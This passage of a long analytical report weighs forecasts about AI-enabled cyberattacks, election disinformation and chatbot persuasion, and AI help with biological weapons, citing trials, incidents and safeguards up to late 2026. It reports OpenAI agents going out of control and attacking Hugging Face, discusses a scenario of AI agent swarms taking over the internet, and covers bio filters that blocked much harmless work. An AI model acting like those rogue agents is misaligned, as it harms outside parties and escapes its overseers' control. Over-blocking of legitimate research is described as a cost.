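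The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Compared with the 2025 level, 21 large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April and 262 percent more in May. Mythos may account for only part of this increase, because the organisations were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, had already gone over it with other AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The developers of the Firefox browser rated Mythos as highly as elite human researchers, although it found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

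Epoch AI concluded that the claims were not just hype. Mythos was a large advance in writing exploits, but its advantage in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, though the test conditions were easier than those attackers usually face. In one of the largest benchmarks, the testers described each flaw to the model and switched off the standard protections.

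Others argued that the danger was still exaggerated. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes an executive at the network equipment maker Cisco who thought the model's speed would help defenders concentrate on the flaws that mattered most. An article from CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that Mythos merely makes it cheaper to find and exploit flaws, and that the leading intelligence agencies have probably been able to do the same for years. Both points may be true, but the second is not very comforting, because small drones also did cheaply what expensive weapons could already do, and their low price let armies use millions of them.

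Withholding the model could only give defenders more time. By September, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), companies were using Chinese models with "Mythos-like capabilities" that anyone can download, run on their own computers and modify. That description is imprecise, because a model can resemble Mythos in some tests and fall well short in others. If it is roughly right, defenders had about five months to prepare.

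### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

Warnings about AI-enabled attacks began before Mythos. In October 2025, Adkins, Evron and Schneier forecast in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that attackers would gain a complete advantage unless people developed new defences that used AI. That December, Axios' *AI models are perfecting their hacking skills* reported that experts expected many AI-enabled attacks in the coming year.

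The forecasts became more urgent after April. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence. The alliance added, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

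On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They wrote that AI-enabled attacks would become "far more widespread and sophisticated" in the coming months, and that defenders had a "limited window" to prepare. They asked every organisation to fix its most dangerous weaknesses, and asked AI companies to give defenders their best models during major incidents. Sabin (2026) noted in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats* that the signatories did not commit to any deadlines or investments.

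In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, warning that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might build a network of hijacked computers capable of "taking over the entire internet".

In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were planning for the political aftermath of a catastrophe. They thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut people off from banks, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within 6 to 12 months. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company did not treat its scenarios as inevitable and used them to prepare for a range of circumstances. The companies' scenarios are thus closer to worst-case planning figures, while the insiders' expectation of a major event within 6 to 12 months is a forecast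 that can be proved wrong.

British officials were more measured. In November Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said there was a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents over the coming months. He said people could now find and exploit old weaknesses on a far greater scale, though AI had not led to new forms of attack. The agency also expected AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief*.

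### A thirty-year script

Lawson regards the companies' planning as a repeat of the cyber warnings of the past thirty years. The people giving these warnings usually claim that a catastrophe is inevitable, that the public will panic, and that Washington will act only afterwards, unless the scenario frightens politicians into acting sooner. Journalists then report that serious people are worried, and readers take the worry as evidence of the threat. The phrase "the day after" comes from a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and RAND later used it for its planning exercises.

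Lawson accepts that planning for disasters is useful but objects that such scenarios can also work as marketing, in this case aimed at Congress. Curi's reporting partly supports this, since the companies' planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress, and executives wanted to influence the laws that would follow a catastrophe. The United States was at war with Iran when Lawson wrote, which provided a rough test of RAND's 1996 scenario. Lawson judged that cyberattacks had been the least effective of Iran's responses.

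In an earlier article, *Beyond Cyber-Doom*, Lawson used military history and research on disasters to argue that such scenarios are unrealistic and encourage harmful policies. Part of the argument is that heavy bombing did not make British, German or Japanese society collapse, so a few days without electricity probably would not either. This is a strong argument against expecting panic but a weaker one against expecting deaths and economic losses, because a long blackout could kill people in hospitals even if everyone stayed calm.

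Thirty years without a catastrophic cyberattack are evidence against a high yearly risk, just as the long absence of nuclear war is evidence against a high yearly risk of nuclear war. If the risk were 10 percent a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for thirty years would be only about 4 percent, but at 2 percent a year it would be about 55 percent. The record is also a poor guide to 2027 if AI has removed whatever held attackers back.

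AI seems to weaken two of the limits that mattered in Ukraine. Serious attacks took hackers months or years to prepare, and Russia had too few hackers to keep up the pace of its attacks. In August 2026, US agencies warned that AI was "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time" needed to develop tools for attacking industrial equipment (Greig 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

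*OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that in July OpenAI's own agents went out of control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AI may therefore make attacks faster and more numerous without making them more controllable. Such attacks would still be poor weapons for a government with a precise aim, but they would increase the risk of another accident like NotPetya.

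*The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports the views of several security experts who share Lawson's irritation. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne took the recent incidents seriously but complained that people were using them as an excuse for arguments about AI doom. Matt Hartman, a former official at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said companies could limit what agents are allowed to do and watch for abnormal behaviour. Matt Tait, who used to work for British signals intelligence, said there was no chance that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run in the wild, because they need machines that exist only in data centres. Tait's point is a good answer to fears of a model that nobody can switch off, but it does not address people who use a model through its normal service or run a smaller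 one themselves.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, said Amodei's warning about the internet was "not a credible warning", because Amodei did not explain how the attack would work, how the hijacked network would survive or how it would evade the police. A threat model has to set out those steps. Martin also has a better forecasting record than most. Early in the Ukraine war, he said cyber operations might influence it at the margins but would not decide it.

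### Attacks, losses and patches up to December 2026

Attackers' use of AI advanced quickly. In November 2025, Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* reported that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and had broken into several. Early in 2026, the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large group of experts, still found that AI could not reliably carry out a whole attack without people, according to TechInformed. Eastgate Software reported that nobody had yet seen a fully autonomous attack outside tests.

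In May Google reported the first known case of attackers using AI to develop an exploit for a flaw unknown to the software's makers (Rowe, 2026, *Google Reports a First*). By November Google had found attackers using a system of AI agents to exploit flaws in real attacks (Arghire, 2026, *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says*). The system needed no human input, but the flaws already had patches (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*), so victims who had installed them would have been safe from those exploits.

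Attacks on infrastructure also became more common. Hackers targeted more than 100 American water systems in July 2026, according to Kovacs (2026), in *CISA*. TechRadar's *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026* reports that some utilities had to run equipment by hand or tell customers to boil their water. Officials suspected an Iranian group, but it is not clear that AI played any part. In August, US agencies described as an "active threat" a separate campaign in which unknown attackers used AI-written scripts against industrial controllers. The agencies judged that the attackers were probably doing reconnaissance for later attacks. These incidents were much milder than the poisoned water and nationwide blackouts Panetta had imagined, but attackers who are still exploring a system have not yet shown what they can do.

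Most of the measurable losses came from ordinary crime. IBM (2026) found that attackers had used AI in a quarter of malicious data breaches, up from about 16 percent a year earlier. These breaches cost an average of \$6 million, compared with \$4.99 million for breaches in general. This doesn't show that AI made them more expensive, since attackers who use AI may also choose richer victims. IBM also sells security services, and its data end in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos. CTV News reports that the FBI put American losses from AI-related scams at more than \$893 million in a year, though scams that deceive people are poor evidence about attacks on power grids.

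A single hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal data on tens of thousands of customers of South Korean banks, then asked Claude Code where to sell it. The theft was serious for the customers, but it did not stop the banks from operating.

THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that studies presented around an August security conference found AI was making familiar attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the old methods. Britain's NCSC made the same assessment in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). The insurer Coalition expects AI to increase claims by making fraud and business email account takeovers more frequent (Underhill, *Coalition*, 2026).

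Horne also said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in one month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the number of attacks that exploited flaws. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) had found that AI was measurably changing how fast flaws were discovered and exploited. The two findings are compatible if attackers were exploiting flaws sooner but not yet exploiting many more of them.

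The situation may have worsened later that month. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reports that Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies hit by AI-enabled attacks and found that the specialist firms he rang for help were fully booked. One person's experience over a weekend is weak evidence of a national trend, but we would expect a shortage of responders early in a rise in attacks.

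### Which forecasts have come due

By early December 2026, no AI-enabled attack had shut down a country's power, water or banks. Several of the forecasts were for later dates, and some had no date.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia will use devastating cyberattacks when it invades Ukraine | Winter 2021–22 | 2022 | Wrong |
| AI agents will carry out whole attacks with minimal human input within 12 to 18 months | 2025 | Mid-2026 to early 2027 | Largely right |
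| A swarm of AI-enabled attacks will come in the next year | December 2025 | End of 2026 | Probably right about numbers |
| Mythos makes large-scale attacks much more likely in 2026 | March 2026 | End of 2026 | No catastrophe so far |
| AI will transform attack and defence within months | June 2026 | No date | Right about finding flaws, unclear about attacks |
| AI-enabled attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated | August 2026 | "Coming months" | Early signs |
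| AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months | September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Not due |
| A major event will occur within 6 to 12 months | October 2026 | April to October 2027 | Not due |
| Britain may see an unprecedented rise in incidents | November 2026 | "Coming months" | Not due |
| AI-powered attacks will hit British infrastructure within two years | November 2026 | November 2028 | Not due |

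The forecasts of capability have been the most accurate. Experts who predicted in 2025 that autonomous attacks were 12 to 18 months away were about right, and if anything slightly underestimated how much AI would do by that November. The forecasts that attacks would become more numerous also look sound, although most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security or AI.

Anthropic's March forecast is harder to score because "much more likely" is not a number. If the risk rose from 2 percent to 10 percent, for example, a quiet year would still be the most likely result.

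The forecast may also have been self-defeating. Project Glasswing was a countermeasure that followed directly from Anthropic's concern about the model, and its participants found and repaired serious flaws. The link between warning and response is much clearer here than for most failed forecasts, but it does not show that attackers would otherwise have found those flaws and used them to cause a catastrophe. The forecast by Adkins and colleagues is similarly hard to test, because it made an exception for AI-assisted defences, which people did start to build.

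The industry insiders whom Curi interviewed will have been wrong about the date if no major event has happened by October 2027. Their forecast is easier to check than most of the others because the companies' own scenarios describe the kind of event they had in mind, which is a large-scale loss of access to banks, the internet, power or water. A wave of fraud or a theft of customer data would not count, however expensive.

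## AI-made disinformation in elections

AI companies warned about machine-written propaganda several years before they warned about AI-enabled hacking. The biggest test of these warnings came in 2024, when AI-made fakes appeared in many countries' elections. As far as researchers could tell, the fakes did not decide any of them. Experiments published since then suggest that talking with a chatbot can change people's political opinions more than seeing a fake video or an advertisement does.

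### From GPT-2 to the elections of 2024

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in a text, but withheld the full version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) lists the misuses the company feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and automated fake posts on social media. OpenAI released a much smaller model first and larger ones over the following months, so that people could study each one before the next appeared. It said it was not sure this was the right decision. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reports that academic language researchers mostly disapproved, saying that the model was nothing special or that OpenAI wanted publicity.

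OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model on 5 November 2019 (Synced, 2019). *GPT-2 1.5B release* stated that OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. People rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility and the next largest model's text 6.72, so holding back the full model probably prevented little. The lack of strong evidence of misuse before the release is only weak evidence that the fears were wrong, because the public did not yet have the full model. OpenAI also forecast that misuse would become more likely if such text became more reliable and coherent.

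In 2018 the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron warned that a well-timed deepfake (a realistic image, recording or video made with AI) could swing an election. They also described a "liar's dividend", in which a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake because people know that deepfakes exist. Similar warnings preceded the 2020 American election, but no wave of political deepfakes followed.

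The warnings returned after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Nearly half the world's population had a chance to vote in 2023 and 2024. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation, made worse by AI, as the most severe short-term global risk. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the debate, collects other forecasts, including one of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". It cites a survey in which 86 percent of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about AI and the spread of false information.

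Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that new technologies generally change society slowly. When Meta released its LLaMA language model in 2023, they argued that it would not cause a tidal wave of misinformation.

### What researchers found in 2024

Kapoor and Narayanan later compared the two views with the evidence in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of political uses of AI in elections around the world. In 39 of them, nobody had meant to deceive. These cases included satire, chatbot errors and open campaigning. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis used a clone of it to speak to voters. The other 39 cases were deceptive, but four of these were financial scams that used politicians' faces.

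Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that the content in each deceptive case would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. The best-known fake was a robocall in January 2024, in which a clone of President Biden's voice told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, the street magician who made the recording said it took him twenty minutes and cost a dollar. A human impersonator could have recorded much the same message.

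A few hundred dollars per fake adds up to a large sum only when someone makes thousands of them. Small drones mattered in Ukraine because armies could afford so many, but there was little sign of fakes in such numbers in 2024. In the News Literacy Project's list from the American election, fakes made without AI, such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, were seven times as common as AI-made ones. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the WIRED database may have missed many cases, but a similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which covered a longer period, had only 133 entries.

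The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, reached similar conclusions in a series of reports. In May 2024 it found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, though some of the 112 had not yet taken place (reported in King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations*). Its study of that summer's British, French and European Parliament elections found only 16 confirmed viral cases in the British campaign and no meaningful effect on any of the results (summarised in IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections*, 2024). The Institute found far more viral AI disinformation in the American presidential campaign but still called the amount moderate (reported in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*).

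Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told a British parliamentary committee that there was "no conclusive evidence" that AI-made disinformation had meaningfully affected an election result in 2024. This does not rule out an effect, because nobody can rerun an election without the disinformation. But the small number of cases makes a large effect unlikely.

### Why the effect seems to have been small

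Kapoor and Narayanan argued before 2024 that the main obstacle for people who run influence campaigns was distributing material rather than making it, and that AI did not make distribution easier. *Don't Panic Yet* similarly argues that attention is limited however much material is available. In terms of the formula for expected harm, AI greatly increased the number of fakes that people could make but not the number that voters saw.

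Demand matters too, because people look for stories that fit what they already believe, and a crude fake satisfies them as well as a polished one. Most people who see political fakes therefore already agree with them. This argument works well for smears and rumours but less well for lies about how to vote, since people of any political view can believe that a polling station has closed. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) lists attempts to reduce turnout among the misuses of AI in that year's elections.

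Voters are also hard to persuade by any means. *Don't Panic Yet* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments that found campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, researchers showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, and the effect was tiny. If professional campaigns with billions of dollars can barely change votes, a few dozen deepfakes are unlikely to change many.

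*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a different explanation. It finds that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to flatter their own side, because deceiving people could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. The consultant behind the Biden call faced a \$6 million fine and 13 felony charges. If this explanation is right, the law held deception back, and if the warnings encouraged enforcement, they may have helped prevent what they predicted. However, rules against such calls predated the warnings about AI, and plenty of people kept making deceptive videos without AI.

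### Romania's annulled election

The most serious case of alleged online interference in 2024 came in Romania. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had trailed far behind in most polls, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote two weeks later.

Declassified intelligence documents alleged that a coordinated campaign had promoted Georgescu on TikTok, using about 25,000 accounts as well as influencers who did not disclose that they were paid. The court cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and AI. But the central allegation was about how supporters spread his videos, not deepfakes that fooled voters. Romanian journalists later reported that a rival party had paid for one of the influencer campaigns that ended up helping him.

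The Romanian case is therefore poor evidence that AI-made content can win an election, but it supports the argument that distribution matters most. It also shows how much harm society's reaction can cause. A court cancelled a national election on the suspicion that the campaign had changed votes, although nobody established how many it had changed.

### Chatbots that argue

AI can also argue with voters one at a time, a use that studies of deepfakes leave out. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested this during three real campaigns. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates, and measured the participant's preference on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and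 colleagues, 2025) reports a larger set of experiments in Britain, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. These experiments compared people whom a chatbot had tried to persuade with people who had no such conversation.

| Experiment | Participants | Average shift among people who initially disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, 1.5 towards Trump |
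| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |
| Britain, political issues | 76,977 | 15.2 points |

Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the American shift towards Harris was roughly four times the effect of advertisements that researchers had tested in earlier elections. About a third of the shift remained a month later in the American experiment, and 36 to 42 percent in a British one.

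The chatbots persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many forecasters had feared, added less than half a point in Britain. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would shift people who disagreed by 26.5 points, but about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. They also trained a small, freely downloadable model to choose its most persuasive replies, and it became at least as persuasive as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Withholding the largest models, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, would therefore not prevent people from using chatbots for persuasion.

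These are strong experiments, but they measured chatbots' capability more than their effect on elections. The participants were paid, knew they were talking to an AI and had no other campaign competing for their attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that chatbots could match human persuaders if people had to take part, but that campaigns could reach large audiences more easily by traditional means. Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with a chatbot.

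A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. In the American experiment, the share of people who said they would vote for Harris rose by about 2.1 percentage points after they talked to the chatbot supporting her. Suppose that one voter in twenty had such a conversation and that a third of the effect lasted until polling day:

$$0.05 \times 2.1 \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.04 \text{ percentage points}$$

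An effect that small would matter only in an extremely close race. If every voter had the conversation, the lasting effect would be 0.7 points, which could decide many elections. A campaign could hardly reach every voter this way, but a company or government that secretly slanted a popular chatbot might come closer, since people would already be using it for other reasons.

### Invented reporters and the American midterms

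In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian influence campaign that used ChatGPT. The operators invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names in small and medium-sized outlets around the world, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher who studies influence operations, said the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

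The operators worked around the distribution problem by getting real publications to spread their material. OpenAI could see how they used ChatGPT, but not whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

AI was also far more visible in the campaign for the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 than two years earlier. By October, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 advertisements made with AI, worth more than \$137 million, compared with \$50,000 in the 2024 cycle (People's Daily Online's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026)). The project thought its figure was almost certainly too low. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) describes attack advertisements with images of defaced Bibles and a board game containing a "Death to America" card.

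The increase in campaign spending on advertisements that used AI undermines any forecast that politicians would continue to avoid AI to protect their reputations. But the spending doesn't measure how many voters those advertisements deceived or persuaded. Paying to broadcast an advertisement is also an ordinary way to reach voters, and decades of research suggest that the effect on them will be small.

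Popular chatbots had uneven safeguards against election disinformation. Ahmed and colleagues at the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested them between February and August. The chatbots consistently rejected false claims about elections, but most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even those they had made themselves. In further tests in October, chatbots still produced fake election images.

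### Harms that these studies would miss

Journalists and fact-checkers compile the databases of deepfakes from cases they notice. A false message in a private group chat, or ordinary text that nobody recognises as AI-written, would probably not appear in the databases. Local elections get less scrutiny than national ones, and Stockwell thinks voters in them may be more open to persuasion. CREST's *Disinformation*, a summary of research on the 2024 elections, notes that influence operations in conflict zones are almost completely unstudied.

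Private conversations with chatbots are even harder to observe. A deepfake has to be public to reach many people, but a slanted chatbot could give each person a different answer and leave nothing public for fact-checkers to examine. The company that runs the chatbot could search its records, but outsiders would have to question the chatbot themselves, without knowing whether other users got the same answers.

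AI could also damage elections without changing how anyone votes. During the British campaign of 2024, people accused a real candidate of being AI-generated because his photograph looked edited, and he received online abuse. People also made pornographic deepfakes of female politicians, which might discourage women from standing. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters will begin to doubt genuine material as well as believe fakes. *Don't Panic Yet* cites research finding that people already tend to be too sceptical of true news, so warnings about deepfakes could make this worse.

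A gradual loss of trust would not show up in a count of viral fakes or in a month-long experiment. Surveys could detect it over several years, but researchers would have to separate the effect of AI from the effects of political polarisation and the decline of newspapers, which were reducing trust before deepfakes existed.

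## AI help with biological weapons

Biological attacks, unlike the election deepfakes of 2024, are so rare that forecasters have almost no cases to count. No terrorist has ever started an epidemic that killed thousands of people. Some experts fear that AI systems could give many more people the necessary skills, and a single successful attack could kill millions.

### Bioterrorism before AI

In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. Five people died, and many experts expected worse to follow. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a 2005 survey in which experts put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50 percent. In December 2008 a US commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent warned that, unless governments acted decisively, terrorists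 would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere in the world by the end of 2013.

No mass-casualty biological attack occurred in either period, but both forecasts are hard to score. The survey covered four kinds of weapon, and insurgents in Iraq did set off bombs containing chlorine, although the blasts caused most of the deaths. The commission's forecast was conditional, and governments did spend heavily on biodefence. But calling that forecast self-defeating would require evidence that the spending stopped plots, and there is little public sign of any that were far advanced.

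The astronomer Martin Rees bet that a biological attack or accident would cause a million casualties within six months, starting no later than 2020. Covid-19 caused far more. Scientists still disagree about whether it came from a laboratory, so nobody knows for certain whether Rees was right.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the money and staff that forecasters worried about. Righetti estimates that it spent about \$60 million in recent prices on weapons of mass destruction, out of a fortune of at least \$500 million. It also had laboratories and followers with science degrees. Between 1990 and 1995 it tried several times to kill people with botulinum toxin, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax bacteria from a building in Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, these attacks killed nobody. The toxin apparently did not work, and the anthrax was a harmless strain. The cult did kill about twenty people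 with the nerve agent sarin, most of them on the Tokyo underground in March 1995.

By contrast, the FBI concluded that one man, Bruce Ivins, had sent the American anthrax letters. Ivins, who worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one trained scientist succeeded where Aum, a rich organisation, had failed. Sceptics reasonably conclude that money does not easily make up for a lack of skill. But a knowledgeable adviser might have caught some of Aum's mistakes, and people now worry that an AI system could give such advice.

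### Tests, plans and experiments

The easiest way to look for uplift is to give a model an exam. In 2025 the research organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. Virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent on the test. METR (2026), a group that tests AI systems, reports that o3 outperformed 94 percent of the experts.

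A model's exam score doesn't show whether a person can use its answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which 57 people with little knowledge of biology attempted computer-based biology tasks. Those with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as those without it (95 percent interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores for comparison. However, the people with AI did worse than the models alone, so they did not make full use of the models.

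Planning studies test something a little closer to an attack. People play the part of attackers and write a plan, with or without AI, and experts grade it. In a 2024 study, RAND gave small teams seven weeks to do this and found no significant difference between the plans written with AI and those written without it. Both sets of plans had serious flaws. RAND used public versions of the models, which often refused to help, so its result is little evidence of how much a model without safeguards would help.

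OpenAI avoided that problem the same year by using a less restricted version of GPT-4. The company tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

Newer models have helped experts more. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists who used its models scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning exercise, against 0.37 for those who used only the internet. The difference was significant, but graders did not think even the best plans would fully work.

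Results for novices remain poor. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a November trial that compared a new model, Beam, with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical influenza virus. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi. This design measures what a new model adds to the models people can already use, which is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to release the new model. But with twenty people and almost no successes, the trial could have detected only a very large difference.

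### The laboratory trial of 2025

Someone with a written plan must still do the laboratory work. Los Alamos ran a pilot in 2025 in which untrained employees tried a simple biological procedure, but it had only ten participants. The best evidence so far on whether AI helps beginners with practical work is a much larger trial by the non-profit Active Site, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

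The researchers recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, whose filters for dangerous requests were switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks. The tasks resembled the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence, but the participants worked with a harmless virus.

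Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent), a difference that could easily be due to chance. AI users succeeded more often on four of the five individual tasks and finished growing human cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model after the trial, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no benefit.

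So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the researchers would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting it. They also supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results before they came out.

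| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual share who completed the core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for beginners. There were only 17 of them, so the ranking of the three groups is uncertain. It is clearer that all three groups overestimated how well novices would do and wrongly expected AI to help them a good deal.

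Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners could not recognise bad advice and did not know what to ask. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos can show how to do manual work. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, think the models' own shortcomings explain more of the result. They re-examined one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any practical work.

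The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having chosen correctly because the right materials were among those they ordered. Laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate for the practical part may have been 41 percent rather than 21 percent. The higher figure probably overstates how easy that part was, since the people who chose well may also have been more skilful in the laboratory.

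According to Rodriguez and colleagues, AI models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled these participants. If so, the 2025 trial is a poor guide to what a novice could do now, but it is still good evidence that high exam scores did not lead to practical success at the time.

### Safeguards without proof

Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards before the Active Site trial began. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with tighter security against theft of the model and filters to block help with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic's policy required these protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use such weapons. The company had not determined that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out.

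Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, made the same distinction in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. He wanted to "bias towards caution" while it was unclear whether the model was dangerous. Anthropic explained that acting early also gave it time to test and refine the protections before it needed them. In July OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent, also without firm evidence that the agent could help a novice do severe harm.

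A worst-case planning figure reflects the difference in harm between two mistakes. If unnecessary filters would only annoy customers but missing filters could lead to an epidemic, a company can sensibly add filters even when it thinks an epidemic very unlikely. The weakness of acting on any risk that a company "cannot rule out" is that almost no evidence could rule it out. Even Active Site's trial, the largest of its kind, could not rule out a large benefit from AI help.

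The safeguards also block harmless work. They stopped so much of it that in August 2026 Anthropic changed its Claude Fable 5 model to block about 85 percent fewer biology requests. Anthropic still barred virology and toxicology work that people could use for good or ill, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not cover the company's outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Anthropic found no evidence that any of them misused it, according to Webull.

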